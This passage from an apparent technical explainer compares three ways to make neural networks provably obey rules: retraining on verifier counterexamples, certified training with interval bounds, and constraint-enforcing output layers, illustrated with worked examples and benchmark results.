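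Repeated rounds of training and verification may never produce a proof. Suppose a model with a single weight θ outputs θ − x, and the output must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. This requires θ to be at least 1, but a value close to 0 is better for the original task. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier that returns the worst violation returns x = 1, and the next round finishes by setting θ to 1. A verifier that returns any violation might instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each round raises θ only to the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2.

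Boetius and colleagues prove that a loop using the worst violations ends for linear models and single neurons, provided the specification is linear and the inputs are bounded. The worst input is then always at one of the region's finitely many corners. In a larger network, the worst input can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. They construct a network with unbounded inputs for which the loop never ends, but leave open the usual case of bounded inputs.

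The theoretical advantage of using the worst violations mattered little in the experiments. On MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, a verifier that stopped at the first violation usually made repair faster, although it often needed more rounds. Searching with a PGD attack first and calling the verifier only when the attack found nothing saved considerably more time on MNIST.

The choice of counterexamples can still determine whether the loop succeeds. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks that certify which states of a system are safe. For a robot arm, training on whole regions of violations produced a verified certificate after about 2,129 iterations, while training on counterexamples from uniform random sampling produced none within 5,000.

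Retraining can also break behaviour that was correct, because it changes the network everywhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid this with controllers that divide all states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. Their method changes the action only in selected cells. Sometimes it must change an action several steps before the failure, because just before a crash, for example, a car may already be going too fast to stop. They prove that the procedure always ends, but it may end with "unknown" instead of a safe controller.

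Verification also adds computation to every round of the loop. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

### Training on bounds

Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss over a whole region of inputs and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Removing individual counterexamples, by contrast, doesn't necessarily make a network easier to verify.

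The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. For a layer with weights W and biases b, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives these formulas:

lowest output = W⁺ × lowest input + W⁻ × highest input + b

highest output = W⁺ × highest input + W⁻ × lowest input + b

W⁺ is W with its negative weights set to 0, and W⁻ is W with its positive weights set to 0. An increasing function such as ReLU or the sigmoid is applied to both ends of the interval.

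Suppose the last layer computes "red" and "octagonal" from two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, and earlier layers have supplied bounds on these values for every image within ε of the running example:

| | At the example | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| red = 0.6h₁ − 0.2h₂ + 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| octagonal = −0.3h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

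Suppose both outputs must stay at or above 0.55. The DL2 loss, max(0.55 − red, 0) + max(0.55 − octagonal, 0), never rises when an output rises, so its value at the two lowest outputs, 0 + 0.03 = 0.03, is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the region. At the example, the loss and its gradient are both 0, but the bound has a nonzero gradient. If training changes the weight from −0.3 to −0.25, the lowest "octagonal" output rises to 0.565 and the bound drops to 0. Every image in the region then satisfies the requirement, including images that were never tested in an attack.

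The same substitution works for any operator that never decreases when one of its inputs increases. With a t-norm, the lowest truth degrees of the parts give a lower bound on the degree of the "and". In the full stop-sign rule, a higher "stop" makes a violation worse, so the bound uses the highest value of "stop" and the lowest values of the other two. The substitution doesn't work for the STL measure because improving one part can lower the overall score, so the parts' lowest values don't always give the lowest score.

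A valid bound proves the crisp property only if the value that the logic counts as satisfaction guarantees that property. A DL2 loss of 0 guarantees it, but a score of 0 in Quantitative Linear Logic doesn't if the formula contains a soft "or". For some Łukasiewicz formulas, no threshold guarantees the property.

### Loose bounds and their cost

Interval arithmetic bounds each output separately, even when the outputs rise and fall together. Suppose the correct class scores 2 + 3t and its rival scores 1 + 3t, where t depends on the image and lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The correct class always scores 1 higher than its rival. Its interval is 1.4 to 2.6 and the rival's is 0.4 to 1.6, so the upper bound on "rival minus correct" is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. The proof fails because this bound would have to be negative.

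Splitting the region at t = 0 gives a bound of −0.4 in each half, which proves the property. We can also bound the difference between the scores directly, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes as the aim of interval bound propagation for classifiers. Merging the subtraction into the last layer cancels out 3t but doesn't remove looseness from earlier layers.

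Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, combine certified training with a logical formula and with splitting. They train a controller together with a second network V, which acts as a measure of energy. For every state x in a box, the following must hold:

V(x) < ρ → (V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(x) ∧ next state is in the box)

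Here ρ and κ are positive constants. If the formula holds, and V is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else, the system returns to its target from any starting state with V(x) < ρ. The loss, which resembles DL2's, is the minimum of ρ − V(x) and the sum of the violations of the two conclusions. If it is 0 or less, the formula holds at x.

Bounds over the whole box would be far too loose, so training divides it into smaller boxes and keeps splitting those it can't prove. In the hardest test, a simulated drone had to hover using estimates of its own state, and the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. Training proved 94% of them, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the rest by splitting further.

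An earlier controller, trained on individual counterexamples, took 8.9 hours to verify. The new one took 0.8 hours, and its region of guaranteed return had 164 times the volume. The problem has eight dimensions, so the region is about 1.9 times as wide in each. The time saving also depended on passing the training boxes to the verifier. Without them, it ran for more than 12 hours without finishing.

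A network can satisfy this formula without being useful, just as one that never recognises a stop sign can satisfy a rule about stop signs. If V is large everywhere, the condition V(x) < ρ almost never holds, so the formula is trivially true. Shi and colleagues therefore add a loss that keeps the region where V(x) < ρ large. They expect the method to work for other properties, but have tested it only on this kind of stability and on systems with at most eight inputs.

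For classifiers, the main drawback is lower accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that networks trained purely on interval bounds are easy to verify but have "sub-par standard performance". Newer methods mix these bounds with the losses that attacks find. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls interpolation between the two "unsound but favourable". The mixture can be lower than the true worst loss, so a low value is no longer a guarantee, and a verifier has to check the trained network.

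Even pure bounds give a guarantee only once training has lowered them far enough. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a loss that makes a safety certificate valid as soon as training converges, without a separate verification cycle. On one test system, however, the smallest network had not converged after 10,000 passes through the training data.

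### Building the rule into the output layer

A constraint-enforcing layer removes forbidden outputs altogether. The Semantic Probabilistic Layer, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) present in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, computes

probability of labels y = q(y) × c(y) / Z

Here q(y) is the probability the network would otherwise give to y, c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 if not, and Z is the sum of q(y) × c(y) over all combinations of labels, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

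If the three outputs of the running example are independent probabilities, the combinations that satisfy the stop-sign rule have a total probability of 0.478. Setting the probability of every forbidden combination to 0 and dividing the others by 0.478 raises the probability of a red, octagonal stop sign from 0.378 to 0.79. The probabilities of "red" and "octagonal" rise to about 0.94 and 0.92, but "stop" falls from 0.9 to 0.79. With a layer that does this, even an untrained network would obey the rule on every image.

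Other layers handle different outputs and constraints:

| Layer | Outputs | Constraints | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCN+ | yes-or-no labels | formulas with "and", "or" and "not" | corrects the labels |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | yes-or-no labels | the same, and can also refer to discrete inputs | gives forbidden combinations probability 0 |
| Disjunctive Refinement Layer | real numbers | linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" | moves each output in turn to the nearest allowed value |
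| Probabilistic Algebraic Layer | real numbers | the same | gives forbidden regions probability 0 |

Support for "or" matters when the allowed outputs form several separate regions. In *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), models with the Disjunctive Refinement Layer had no violations, while models with an earlier layer for linear constraints scored up to 100% on a measure of violations when the constraints contained "or".

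*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) tested the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer on recorded paths of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus. The networks predicted later positions from five observed ones, and a map marked the areas that the people and vehicles could not enter. An ordinary network put 14–21% of the probability in forbidden areas. DeepSeaProbLog, which uses a loss to encourage the constraint, put 36–49% there. The new layer put 0% there and also fitted the real paths better than either. Its total Z is an integral, which the software prepares once before training. This took 17 seconds for the largest case on a complicated map, but the predictions had only two coordinates, and the computation needed grows quickly with the number of coordinates.

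Obeying a rule doesn't always make predictions more accurate. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compare CCN+ with a solver that takes the finished prediction and changes as few labels as possible to satisfy the formula. They also test a network that predicts the labels one after another and learns only from examples, without being given the formula. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points relative to an ordinary network:

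| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver | One label after another | Violations, ordinary network | Violations, one label after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

CCN+ and the solver both guarantee zero violations, but only the solver clearly improves accuracy. The network that predicts labels one at a time is the most accurate and almost never violates the formula, but it isn't guaranteed to satisfy it.

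With real-valued outputs, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer raised the average error by 38% at two clauses per variable, and its preparation step timed out on harder formulas. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect the error rose because the layer corrects outputs one at a time. Suppose the rule is "y₁ ≤ 0.2 or y₂ ≥ 0.9" and the network predicts y₁ = 0.3 and y₂ = 0.5. A layer that handles y₁ first leaves it at 0.3, because a suitable y₂ still exists. It then has to raise y₂ by 0.4, even though lowering y₁ by 0.1 would have satisfied the rule.

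### Which rules a layer can enforce

A layer can enforce a rule if it can check the rule on one input at a time. The stop-sign rule qualifies because it relates three outputs for the same image. The rule for the car in the Vehicle example also qualifies, because the two readings determine a range of allowed outputs and a final step could move the network's output into that range. The car rule needs a layer whose constraint can depend on the input, which some designs don't support. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) gives MultiplexNet as an example of such a design.

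The rule "The class stays the same for every image within ε of this photograph" is harder to enforce, because it relates the network's outputs on infinitely many images. The layer receives only the outputs for the current image. It could compare that image with stored photographs and enforce their labels, but this would not help with a stop sign that nobody has photographed before. Such a rule needs a method that analyzes the whole region within ε.

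| | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on counterexamples | the property, if a verifier finally proves it | every input in the verified regions | repeated verification, with no assurance of an end |
| Certified training | the property, once the bound is low enough or a verifier finishes the proof | every input in the regions proved for the final weights | lower accuracy, and many splits when there are many inputs |
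| Constraint-enforcing layer | outputs that obey the rule | every possible input | extra computation, a limited range of rules, and sometimes lower accuracy |

The constraint-enforcing layer's guarantee covers the most inputs but may be the least useful, since a network that misses every real stop sign can still satisfy the stop-sign rule. Verification can rule out such misses, but only near the labelled photographs it checks. An engineer who needs both guarantees can combine the methods. Flinkow and colleagues note that logical losses also work with networks that have constraint-enforcing layers.
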